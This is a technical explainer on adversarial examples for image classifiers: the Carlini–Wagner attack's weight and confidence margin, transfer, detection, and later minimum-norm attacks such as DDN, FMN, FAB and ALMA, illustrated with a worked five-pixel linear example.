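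The range from 0.1 to 1 depends on the network and the pixel units. Larger logits act like a larger c. The defensively distilled network's logits were about 83 times as large as the ordinary network's, which suggests a useful range of very roughly 0.001 to 0.01 for that network. With pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, squared distances are 65,025 times as large, so c has to grow by the same factor.

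### Greedy early steps

Carlini and Wagner attribute the larger perturbations at large c to greedy early steps, which lower the loss without regard to distance. When c is just large enough for the attack to succeed, gradient descent reduces the loss and the distance together.

This effect doesn't appear in the five-pixel example if the attack uses plain gradient descent with small steps. The lead falls fastest along w, which is also the shortest way to the boundary, so even a greedy run goes in the right direction.

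The effect appears if every pixel moves by the same small amount at each step, which is roughly what Adam does at first. A pixel with weight w_i then moves until the two terms balance, when it has changed by c|w_i|/2. With c = 1, the three pixels of weight 1 would stop at 0.5, but the classes already tie when all five pixels have changed by 0.25, before the distance term has stopped any of them. The perturbation is then the l∞ solution, whose length is 0.56 instead of 0.5.

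With c = 0.269, the three pixels of weight 1 stop at 0.13 and the second pixel stops at −0.27. The first pixel continues alone to 0.35, where the classes tie. This perturbation has length 0.501, almost the minimum. Lowering c after a success now has a clear benefit. For the five successful weights in the search, in order, the lengths at the first tie are 0.56, 0.56, 0.51, 0.501 and 0.500.

Adam should be able to recover from a greedy start here if it has enough steps. It averages recent gradients, and the boundary is flat, so the perturbation can slide along it towards w/8. But the boundary of a deep network is curved, and a detour at the start may lead to a local minimum that later steps can't leave.

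### The seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner also searched for c when they compared seven losses, trying 20 values for each loss on each of 1,000 MNIST instances. The table has the results for random target classes with the tanh change of variables. In the formulas, p_t is the target's probability, s_p is the highest other probability minus p_t, and s_z is the highest other logit minus the target's logit.

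| Loss | Formula | Success rate | Mean l2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − cross-entropy for the target (as printed) | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | max(s_p, 0) | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | log(1 + exp(s_p)) − log 2 | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) (as printed) | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6 | max(s_z, 0) | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7 | log(1 + exp(s_z)) − log 2 | 100% | 3.53 |

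The logit margin f6 became the basis of the final attack. Its mean perturbation size is not the lowest in the table, but the means include only successful attacks, so they are comparable only between losses with similar success rates. The mean of 3.22 for f2 comes from the 44% of cases in which it succeeded, which were probably the easier ones. With projection instead of tanh, f2 succeeded in 74% of cases and its mean rose to 15.06. For the hardest target classes with tanh, f2 has a mean of 2.93, less than half of f6's 6.03, but it succeeded only 18% of the time.

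The paper calls cross-entropy (f1) the worst-performing loss, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Cross-entropy succeeded on every instance, while f2, f3 and f4 failed on about half. The paper also mentions a factor of three between the best and worst losses, but the mean for f1 is only 25% above the mean for f6, or about 12% in length if the figures are squared distances.

Two of the formulas cannot be right as printed. Minimising f1 would raise the cross-entropy for the target class and push the image away from that class, so the sign must be wrong. In f5, 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined.

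The most natural correction for f5 is −log(2p_t), which reaches zero when the target's probability is one half. But this equals the target's cross-entropy minus log 2, so it would differ from a corrected f1 only by a constant. The two would have the same gradients and should have given the same results. Another possible correction, log(2 − 2p_t), is almost flat when p_t is near zero, much like f4, so a success rate of 100% would be surprising.

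The gradients reported for f1 are also inconsistent with targeted cross-entropy, which should have a strong gradient from the start. Carlini and Wagner give the average gradient of f1 as 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, an increase that fits a loss built on the probability itself.

We therefore can't tell from the paper exactly which loss functions the f1 and f5 experiments used. The table may contain cross-entropy twice, with means 25% and 3% above that of f6. The table is good evidence against f2, f3 and f4, which depend on probabilities without taking their logarithm, but it is not enough to reject cross-entropy. The experiment on defensively distilled networks is more convincing, because there L-BFGS failed with cross-entropy and worked again with the logit-based loss.

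### Cost and library defaults

Twenty runs of 10,000 steps add up to 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target class. Targeting all nine wrong classes of an MNIST image takes 1.8 million, while a typical PGD attack takes 20 to 100. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps per run for completeness, although 1,000 were usually enough. They report that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier l2 and l∞ attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes on any instance.

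The Carlini–Wagner l0 and l∞ attacks use a search that takes less computation. It starts from a very low value such as 10⁻⁴, doubles c after each failure and stops at the first success, so c can end up almost twice as large as necessary. Some later attacks avoid repeated runs by adjusting the balance between perturbation size and loss during a single run.

Software libraries have reduced the computation in different ways. Foolbox keeps the number of runs and steps in Carlini's code but stops runs early by default. ARES and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) use far fewer steps. Torchattacks skips the search because of the time it takes and uses the same c for every image.

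| Implementation | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps | First c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.001 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.001 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 (fixed) |

Users can change these defaults. The step counts are also not fully comparable, because ART replaces Adam with a line search that tries several step sizes in each iteration, so ten of its iterations take more computation than ten Adam steps. Even so, two papers reporting "the Carlini–Wagner attack" at default settings may have used attacks whose step counts differ by a factor of almost 2,000.

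### Too few steps

A shortage of steps can look like a weight that is too small. In the five-pixel example, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 gives a perturbation of length

2c(1 − 0.98ⁿ)

after n steps, until it reaches the boundary. With c = 0.255, the last value in the search above, it needs about 200 steps to get there. If each run has only 50 steps, every c below 0.39 fails, and with 10 steps every c below 1.37 fails. The search then settles on a larger c than necessary. That does little harm in this example, but on a deep network it makes the early steps greedier.

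With Adam, the attack may fail however large c is, because Adam typically changes each variable by at most about the learning rate per step, regardless of the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.01, 50 steps can move the tanh variable of a mid-grey pixel from 0 to about 0.5, which changes the pixel by 0.23. In the five-pixel example, a tie requires at least one pixel to change by 0.25, so the attack fails for every c. This problem is less likely on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where the l∞ attack with random targets needed an average change of 0.013 per pixel.

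According to a comment in Carlini's code, a small number of steps requires a large learning rate and gives poor results. ARES does use a larger learning rate, 0.2, with its 200 steps.

Short runs also occur in published evaluations. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) used Foolbox with nine runs starting from c = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, which they call common settings, but with only 50 steps per run. Their own attack was far stronger than their versions of Carlini–Wagner on classifiers that pick one of several networks at random. Their attack takes this random choice into account, which probably explains much of the gap, but using only 50 steps may also have weakened the Carlini–Wagner results.

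### A poor starting value

Carlini notes that the first value of c is unimportant if the number of runs is large. With few runs, it can determine whether the attack succeeds. Nine runs that start at 0.001 and multiply c by 10 after each failure reach 100,000, but doubling c instead reaches only 0.256. That would barely be enough for the five-pixel example, and an image that needs c to be at least 0.3 would wrongly appear to resist the attack.

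Starting the search at c = 0.001 suits the logit margin. The probability-based f4 needed a weight of about a million on average, so even if c grew tenfold after each run, the search would not reach that weight until the tenth run.

Starting with c too high is safer than starting too low, but it also uses up runs. If the first c succeeds, the lower bound is still 0, and each further success only halves c. Nine runs that start at 1 and always succeed end at about 0.004. Until c is close to the threshold, the optimization is likely to prioritize changing the classification over keeping the perturbation small.

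A fixed c can be too small for some images and too large for others. With Torchattacks' value of 1, the attack fails on an image with a threshold of 2 and may perturb an image with a threshold of 0.01 more than necessary.

### Misleading failures and lost successes

Suppose a run with c = 1 ends in a poor local minimum, although c = 0.3 would have succeeded. The search then sets its lower bound to 1 and never tries a smaller value. It may still succeed at c = 10 and bisect between 1 and 10, but it returns the best result from a range where every weight is too large. Random starting points make such a failure less likely.

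If the user asks for at least ten runs, Carlini's code sets c to its current upper bound for the last run. If no earlier run has succeeded on an image, that bound is still 10¹⁰. Otherwise, it is the smallest c that has succeeded, and the last run repeats the attack with that c from the same starting point, which should give nearly the same result.

An implementation that checks only the last step of each run can also miss successes from earlier steps, because with the clipped loss the image can keep moving back and forth across the boundary, as it did in the five-pixel example with c = 100.

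The fraction of steps that are adversarial depends on c. In the five-pixel example with a step size of 0.01, about three in four steps are adversarial when c = 1, one in six when c = 0.3, and one in 37 when c = 0.255. The search moves c towards the threshold, where the last step of a run is least likely to be adversarial. An implementation that checked only the last step would record most of these runs as failures and raise c again. Carlini's code avoids this by checking every step.

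## The confidence margin κ

The confidence margin κ is the amount by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit before the loss stops falling. The binary search looks for a weight c that brings the image to that point. Carlini and Wagner describe this control over the confidence of the mistake as a side benefit of their loss.

### How κ and c interact

The margin κ sets where the attack stops, and c determines whether it gets there. In the five-pixel example, a perturbation of length r along w changes the true class's lead to 2 − 4r, so the attack minimises

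r² + c · max(2 − 4r, −κ)

The loss stops falling at r = (2 + κ)/4, which is 0.625 for κ = 0.5, compared with 0.5 for a tie. Before that point the two terms balance at r = 2c, as they did without a margin, so reaching it requires c to be at least 0.3125. Any c between 0.25 and 0.3125 changes the class, but the wrong class leads by less than 0.5.

The pixel box limits how large κ can be. At κ = 0.67 the first pixel turns fully white, and any further lead has to come from pixels with smaller weights. At κ = 1.25 the second pixel turns fully black. At κ = 2 the only solution is the corner of the box, and above 2 there is no solution.

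| κ | Smallest sufficient c | l2 size | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

The test for success has to include κ too. If any step that reached the target label counted as a success, the closest successful image would lie just past the boundary, whatever κ was. Carlini's code therefore subtracts κ from the target's logit before checking which class has the highest logit. With κ = 0.5, a run with c = 0.3 changes the label but counts as a failure, so the search raises c.

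### Why κ is hard to compare between networks

Because κ is a difference between logits, its effect depends on their scale. If we double the logits in the five-pixel example, κ = 0.5 requires a perturbation of length only 0.5625. To get the same image as before, the attacker has to double κ and halve c.

If two logits differ by 20, their absolute values add up to at least 20. On the ordinary network from the distillation experiments, the absolute values of all ten logits added up to only 5.8 on average. A lead of 20 therefore requires unusually large logits on that network, though it is small for the distilled network.

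Distillation is an extreme case, but logits also differ between ordinary networks. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, plotted the logits of correctly classified images for several networks. The distributions varied between classes and were very different for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which were trained on the same ImageNet data.

A given κ guarantees the same minimum probability for the target class on every network with the same number of classes. With ten classes, this minimum is 1/(1 + 9e^(−κ)), which is 0.94 for κ = 5, 0.9996 for κ = 10, and within 2 × 10^(−8) of 1 for κ = 20. The probability is a poor guide to how far the image is from the decision boundary.

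One way to choose a meaningful κ is to compare it with the network's confidence on unaltered images. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a way to detect adversarial examples, draws κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. This range gives the adversarial images about the same spread of confidence as the originals. In the five-pixel example, the equivalent choice is κ = 2, because the true class leads by 2 on the unaltered image.

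### Confidence under a fixed budget

PGD has no equivalent of κ, and its final confidence depends on ε. In the five-pixel example, PGD with an l∞ bound of ε gives the wrong class a lead of 8ε − 2, so an attacker who wants a lead of 0.5 needs ε = 0.3125.

A fixed ε produces perturbations of similar size across a set of images, but very different leads. Images that start close to the boundary end up far beyond it, while others never cross it. A fixed κ gives successful images roughly the same lead, using perturbations of different sizes.

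### What a larger margin buys

Attackers accept the larger perturbation that a larger margin requires mainly for the sake of transfer, which means building an adversarial example on one network, the surrogate, and using it against another. The two networks have different decision boundaries, so an image that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the other network's.

Suppose a second five-pixel classifier swaps the weights of the first and third pixels. A perturbation of length r along the original w lowers the second classifier's lead by 3r instead of 4r. Its label changes only if r is above 2/3, so the attacker needs κ above 0.67. The result also depends on the perturbation's direction. The l∞ solution, which moves every pixel by 0.25, produces a tie on both classifiers without extra margin, because their weights have the same signs.

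Carlini and Wagner tested transfer between two MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained on half of the training data. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the success rate rose roughly linearly to nearly 100%, where it stayed. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. The attack takes its gradients from the unprotected network, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that had stopped earlier attacks on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defence build high-confidence examples on an unprotected network and show that they do not transfer.

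Chen and colleagues repeated the test on distilled networks, using the Carlini–Wagner attack and their own elastic-net attack. They chose target classes at random and counted a transfer as successful only if the distilled network predicted the target. The sizes in the table are averages over successful transfers.

| κ | Carlini–Wagner, success | Carlini–Wagner, l2 size | Elastic net, success | Elastic net, l2 size |
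|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

On the undefended network, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average l2 distance of 1.97 with κ = 0 and well over twice that with κ = 40.

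Both success rates eventually fall as κ increases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may fail to find an image with the required lead when κ is very large. This fits the five-pixel example, where the box rules out any lead above 2. At κ = 60, the largest pixel change in a successful image averaged about 0.98, so at least some pixels could hardly change any further. For the hardest target class of each image, Carlini–Wagner's success peaked at 30.5% with κ = 35 and fell to zero by κ = 55. The elastic-net attack reached 87% at κ = 50.

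Chen and colleagues conclude that l1-based examples transfer better. The table only partly supports this, because the Carlini–Wagner attack does slightly better at κ = 20 and κ = 30. The elastic-net attack does clearly better only where Carlini–Wagner's success levels off and then declines. The two attacks also used different solvers, which may account for part of the elastic-net attack's advantage. Both ran for 1,000 steps per value of c. Carlini and Wagner usually ran 10,000, which may help explain why they reported full transfer at κ = 40.

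The same experiment included an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD, which transferred in less than 2% of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attack having no parameter like κ. But they had searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image, so its examples were also nearly minimal. A fairer comparison would have raised ε beyond that minimum, because a larger ε, like a larger κ, increases the lead.

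Three recent studies look at influences on transfer other than κ. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tests targeted transfer on ImageNet-type images with an l∞ budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, targeted cross-entropy succeeded in only 0.2% of cases on average. Targeted cross-entropy loses its gradient once the target is far ahead, which may have contributed to this low rate. Attacking local regions of the image as well as the whole raised the rate to 10.2% by changing what the attack optimised, without allowing a larger perturbation.

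*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that using a different surrogate can also produce high transfer rates under the usual test protocol, and warns that this protocol can overestimate transferability. The warning seems relevant to the 2016 experiment, where the two networks had the same architecture and similar training data.

Attacks do not necessarily transfer better from a more robust surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations of surrogate robustness with transfer attack success were between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor, but with only ten networks a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

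The direct evidence for κ comes mainly from small MNIST networks. It shows convincingly that a larger margin helps on those networks, but it doesn't justify using the values 20 and 40 on others.

### Over-optimised examples

A large margin can also make the attack easier to detect. Ozbulak and colleagues call an adversarial example over-optimised if the attack keeps raising its logits after the target's probability has reached 100%. This shows in the logits but not in the softmax output. In one of their examples, ResNet-50 classifies three altered versions of an arctic fox as a radio, all with a probability of 1 but with very different logits. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 40 on 1,000 images, the probability reached its ceiling within a few steps, while the highest logit continued to rise.

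Their detector sets a threshold for each class:

threshold = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the class's logit among correctly classified training images. The detector flags an image if the logit of its predicted class is above the threshold. With k = 3, it flagged at most 0.07% of unaltered images on any of the five networks. Ozbulak and colleagues then set k for each network to the smallest value that produced no false alarms on the training and test images.

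To see how much room this left an attacker, they generated 500 adversarial examples for each class they studied and recorded the highest logit. "Coverage" in the table is the share of the range from zero to that logit that lies above the threshold, averaged over classes.

| Network | k without false alarms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2.2 | 26% |
| Extended LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 68% |
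| VGG-16, ImageNet | 4.6 | 75% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.9 | 79% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 4.9 | 89% |

The paper describes coverage as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but it is not a detection rate. If the threshold is 20 and the highest adversarial logit is 100, coverage is 80%. But an attack with κ = 0 might never produce a logit above 20, and the detector would then miss every example. Coverage grows with image resolution mainly because attacks can reach much higher logits on larger images. The highest logits on ImageNet were about 200 times those on MNIST.

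The detector checks the size of one logit, so it measures κ only indirectly. κ is a difference between two logits, and an attack can increase that difference by lowering the logits of the other classes. The detector also applies to the iterative gradient-sign attack, which uses cross-entropy and produced logits above the thresholds, though lower than those from Carlini–Wagner.

### Detecting minimal examples with a second attack

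Examples with κ = 0 have the opposite weakness, because a small further change can undo them. Rounding to 256 brightness levels moves each pixel by up to 1/510. In the five-pixel example, this can reduce the wrong class's lead by as much as 8/510, or about 0.016, which is enough to reverse a minimal attack. A κ slightly above 0.016 prevents this.

*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) uses this weakness to detect adversarial examples. It runs an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack on every incoming image and measures the size of the perturbation needed to change the classification. If an earlier attack has moved the image to the boundary, a tiny step is enough to cross it again. An unaltered image is usually farther away. In the five-pixel example, the original image needs a perturbation of length 0.5, while a minimal adversarial example needs one of length almost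 zero.

The paper proves that the l2 version of the detector can separate attacked from unaltered images perfectly in the limit as the number of steps in the first attack grows. The proof assumes κ = 0, a piecewise linear network, a large enough c and suitably shrinking step sizes. The first attack becomes easier to detect as it gets better at minimising its perturbation.

The experiment on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 attacked images and 5,000 unaltered ones for l2. With the threshold that maximised accuracy, the detector caught 4,803 of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 191 of the others, an accuracy of 96.1%. If we pick one attacked and one unaltered image at random, the attacked one needs the smaller second perturbation about 99.1% of the time. Accuracy was 89.6% for l0 and 91.1% for l∞. The l2 counts in the paper's table match the reported accuracy, but its text gives conflicting figures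 of 16 false alarms and 56 missed attacks.

The second attack often restores the original label as well. It did so for 99.94% of images after an untargeted l2 attack, but for only 73.32% after a targeted one, because the class nearest to a targeted example may not be the original. Targeted examples were still slightly easier to detect.

A fixed-budget attack that uses its whole budget usually ends up well past the decision boundary, so this detector should be less effective against it. Other detectors may catch it more easily because its perturbation is larger than necessary.

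### Choosing κ to evade a detector

An attacker who knows about the second attack can raise κ. In the five-pixel example, an image with a lead of κ needs a second perturbation of length κ/4. At κ = 2 this length is 0.5, the same as for the unaltered image, so the detector cannot tell the two apart. However, the first perturbation must then have length 1.12 instead of 0.5.

Evading the logit threshold requires the opposite adjustment, a lower κ. Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker can easily evade it by limiting the logits during the attack, and they propose it only as a first filter that needs little computation. A moderate κ may avoid both detectors. Most unaltered images pass both tests, so there is no general reason why an adversarial image with similar logits and a similar distance to the boundary should fail.

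Experiments with other detectors confirm that performance at κ = 0 can be misleading. One type uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), calculated from an image's distances to its neighbours. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) trained and tested LID detectors on the same attack at the same κ. On CIFAR-10, they caught about 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples with κ = 0, but detection tended to fall markedly at higher values, especially 20 and 30. Training on a mixture of five κ values from 0 to 40 didn't help, and detection stayed below 45% for every attack tested. Even at κ = 0, the detector caught only 42% of elastic-net examples.

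The attacker does not need to know that the detector exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that LID misses high-confidence examples built on the original classifier with no attempt to evade detection. *ML-LOO* tested LID and two other detectors on attacks with κ = 0, κ = 50 and a random mixture of κ values, and none of the three detected the mixture effectively. The paper's own detector, which uses feature attribution, performed more consistently across the three settings.

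Combining tests can make κ harder to choose. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses one test for low confidence and another, called K-density, for images unlike the training data. With κ = 0, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to this defence passed the density test but failed the confidence test. With κ = 5, none of its examples passed the density test on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is evidence that simply raising κ does not defeat the combined tests, but the experiment included only one value above 0, and a value between 0 and 5 or a stronger attack might have passed both.

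## Attacks that adjust the balance during the run

The binary search keeps c fixed during each run and adjusts it only between runs. Later minimum-norm attacks adjust the balance after every step, so one run of 100 to 1,000 steps can replace nine runs of 10,000.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best c that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for each MNIST image. These values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ (about 0.0005 to 32), and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values.

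The table lists six later attacks, with the quantity that each adjusts in place of c.

| Attack | In place of c | Loss | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (decoupled direction and norm) | Required length ε | Cross-entropy | l2 |
| FMN (fast minimum-norm) | Upper limit ε | Margin | l0, l1, l2, l∞ |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | Nothing; each step aims at the boundary | Logit differences, treated as linear | l1, l2, l∞ |
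| ALMA (augmented Lagrangian) | Multiplier μ | DLR | l1, l2 and other distances |
| PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) | Ratio of two weights | Smoothed margin | l0, l1, l2, l∞ |
| APGD-min | Upper limit ε | Cross-entropy or DLR | l1, l2, l∞ |

### DDN: a norm that shrinks after success

DDN keeps the perturbation at a set length ε and changes that length after every step. It starts from the original image with ε = 1 and repeats four operations:

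1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy and rescale it to a chosen step length.
2. Add it to the perturbation.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the image to the pixel box.

The usual γ is 0.05. Rony and colleagues chose it so that 100 reductions could take ε from 1 to below 0.006, close to the smallest possible change to an image with 256 brightness levels.

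In the five-pixel example, the gradient always points along w, so only the perturbation's length changes. The true class leads by 2 − 4ε, so the boundary is at ε = 0.5. To keep the example short, suppose ε starts at 0.48. The unaltered image is correctly classified, so the first update raises ε.

| Update | ε | Lead of the true class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | −0.016 | Wrong |
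| 2 | 0.479 | 0.085 | Correct |
| 3 | 0.503 | −0.011 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.090 | Correct |
| 5 | 0.501 | −0.006 | Wrong |

The perturbation crosses the boundary at every update. A reduction followed by an increase multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths shrink by 0.25% per pair. The seventh update gives a length of 0.5002, and the ninth falls just short of the boundary. DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. From the standard start of ε = 1, it would need 15 reductions before its first failure.

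Cross-entropy does less harm in DDN than in a weighted sum. The loss can grow without limit, but DDN doesn't trade it off against the norm, because it raises or lowers ε based only on the predicted label. DDN also rescales the gradient, which compensates for its small size when the network is confident but can't recover a gradient that has rounded to zero.

The original experiments compared DDN with a Carlini–Wagner search that used nine runs of up to 10,000 steps each. The perturbation sizes are means over successful untargeted attacks.

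| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, l2 size | Gradients per image | DDN with 100 steps, l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 54,007 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 |

DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in less than ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. DDN failed on 0.4% of these images with 100 steps and on none with 300. Carlini–Wagner kept a small advantage in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where its mean perturbation size was 0.280, compared with 0.287 for DDN even with 1,000 steps.

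Neither attack reliably found the smallest perturbation. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the mean perturbation size was 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.84 for DDN with 1,000 steps. Taking the smallest result for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered the mean to 1.69.

### FMN: estimating the distance first

DDN works only for l2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other norms with an attack called FMN. FMN treats ε as an upper limit on the perturbation's size, as PGD does, because forcing every perturbation to have size ε would hinder the search under sparse norms such as l0 and l1.

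FMN also estimates ε instead of starting from a fixed value. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖ + lead / ‖∇lead‖\*

where the lead is the true-class logit minus the highest wrong-class logit, and ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The dual norm gives the fastest possible fall in the lead per unit of perturbation size. It is l2 for an l2 attack, l1 for an l∞ attack, and l∞ for an l1 attack.

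For the unaltered five-pixel image, the estimate is 2/4 = 0.5 under l2 and 2/8 = 0.25 under l∞. Both are exact because the classifier is linear. Under l1, the estimate is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, which is below the true distance of 0.75 because the formula ignores the allowed range of pixel values.

After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ when the image is adversarial and by 1 + γ when it is not, and never lets a reduction leave ε above the size of the best success. Unlike in DDN, γ falls during the run. At step k of K it is

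γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Pintor and colleagues reduced γ from an initial 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001 by cosine decay, which allows large corrections early and makes the final oscillations around the boundary very small.

FMN's projection is a weak point under l1 because it projects onto the l1 ball before clipping to the pixel box, and this order wastes part of the budget. In the five-pixel example, with an initial step length of 5, one of the values used in the experiments, FMN's first step gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). The estimate of ε stays at 0.67, and each later step returns to the same point until the step length falls below 2/3, about three-quarters of the way through the run, when the second pixel starts to change.

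FMN uses the margin instead of cross-entropy because confident predictions affect the margin's gradient less. The margin also helps in the earlier three-class example, where DDN follows the cross-entropy gradient straight up and finds errors only at lengths above 1. The margin's gradient points towards one wrong class, so FMN's first estimate is the true minimum, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

In the original tests, each attack had at least 1,000 forward passes per run. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks, using the best settings for each image.

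| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FAB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, Zhang and colleagues | No median | 0.79 | 2.97 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Choosing settings per image meant running each attack up to 16 times, so these figures overstate how well every attack performs. The Carlini–Wagner runs also had only 250 steps per value of c. FMN's clearest gains were under l1, despite the problem with its projection.

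Later versions changed the gradient step but not the rule for ε. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule replaceable and searches for a good combination. *HO-FMN* (2024) starts with an infinite ε, so the perturbation can be any size in the first steps.

### FAB: projecting onto a linearised boundary

FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), replaces the network at each step with its linear approximation, which makes the decision boundary flat. It then calculates the nearest point on that boundary with valid pixel values. This method uses neither a weight nor a budget.

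In the five-pixel example, this surface is the true boundary, w·δ = 2. The nearest point is w/8 under l2 and (0.5, −0.25, 0, 0, 0) under l1, so FAB handles the box correctly, which FMN has difficulty doing. For a deep network, the approximation changes from point to point, so FAB has to repeat the calculation. It can aim slightly past the surface, for example by 5%, to make success more likely. After a success, FAB steps back towards the original image to reduce the perturbation.

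Most of FAB's computation goes into gradients. To find the nearest boundary, it needs one gradient per class at each step, so 100 steps on a ten-class network take about 1,000 backward passes. This is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a targeted version tries only a few likely classes.

### ALMA: a multiplier for each image

ALMA keeps a weighted sum but changes the weight at every step. It builds on augmented Lagrangians, a standard tool for constrained optimisation.

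A squared penalty on the lead stops short of the boundary at any finite weight, and a very large weight makes the problem harder for gradient descent. An augmented Lagrangian keeps the weight moderate and adds a linear term with a coefficient μ, the multiplier. In the five-pixel example, with a weight of ½ on the square, the attack minimises

r² + μ(2 − 4r) + ½(2 − 4r)²

After each minimisation, the method adds the remaining lead to μ and minimises again.

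| Round | μ | l2 size | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.494 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.003 |

The multiplier μ converges to 0.25, which is also the smallest c that works in the Carlini–Wagner objective. The method adjusts μ using the size of the remaining lead, whereas the binary search uses only whether a run succeeded. If the perturbation overshoots, the lead is negative and μ falls.

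Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found the standard augmented Lagrangian method too slow for attacks because it needs a full minimisation in every round. Their attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at each step. It replaces the lead with sign-reversed DLR, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, and replaces the squared term with a penalty that rises steeply before the boundary and flattens after it.

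ALMA updates μ using the slope of this penalty at the current image. If μ and the penalty's steepness ρ are both 1, the slope is 2.125 for a sign-reversed DLR of 0.5 and 0.44 for a value of −0.5. Using these slopes directly makes μ spike, so in a 1,000-step run ALMA sets μ to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the slope, which gives 1.11 or 0.94 in these examples. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final l2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and DLR has barely improved over ten steps.

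With 1,000 steps, ALMA's typical l2 distance was 0.38 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on ImageNet. A Carlini–Wagner search that used more than 67,000 forward passes per image reached 0.40 and 0.57. These distances are geometric means of the medians on three networks. Under l1 on ImageNet, ALMA's perturbations were larger than FMN's (12.10 compared with 7.58), but FMN failed on about 6% of the images.

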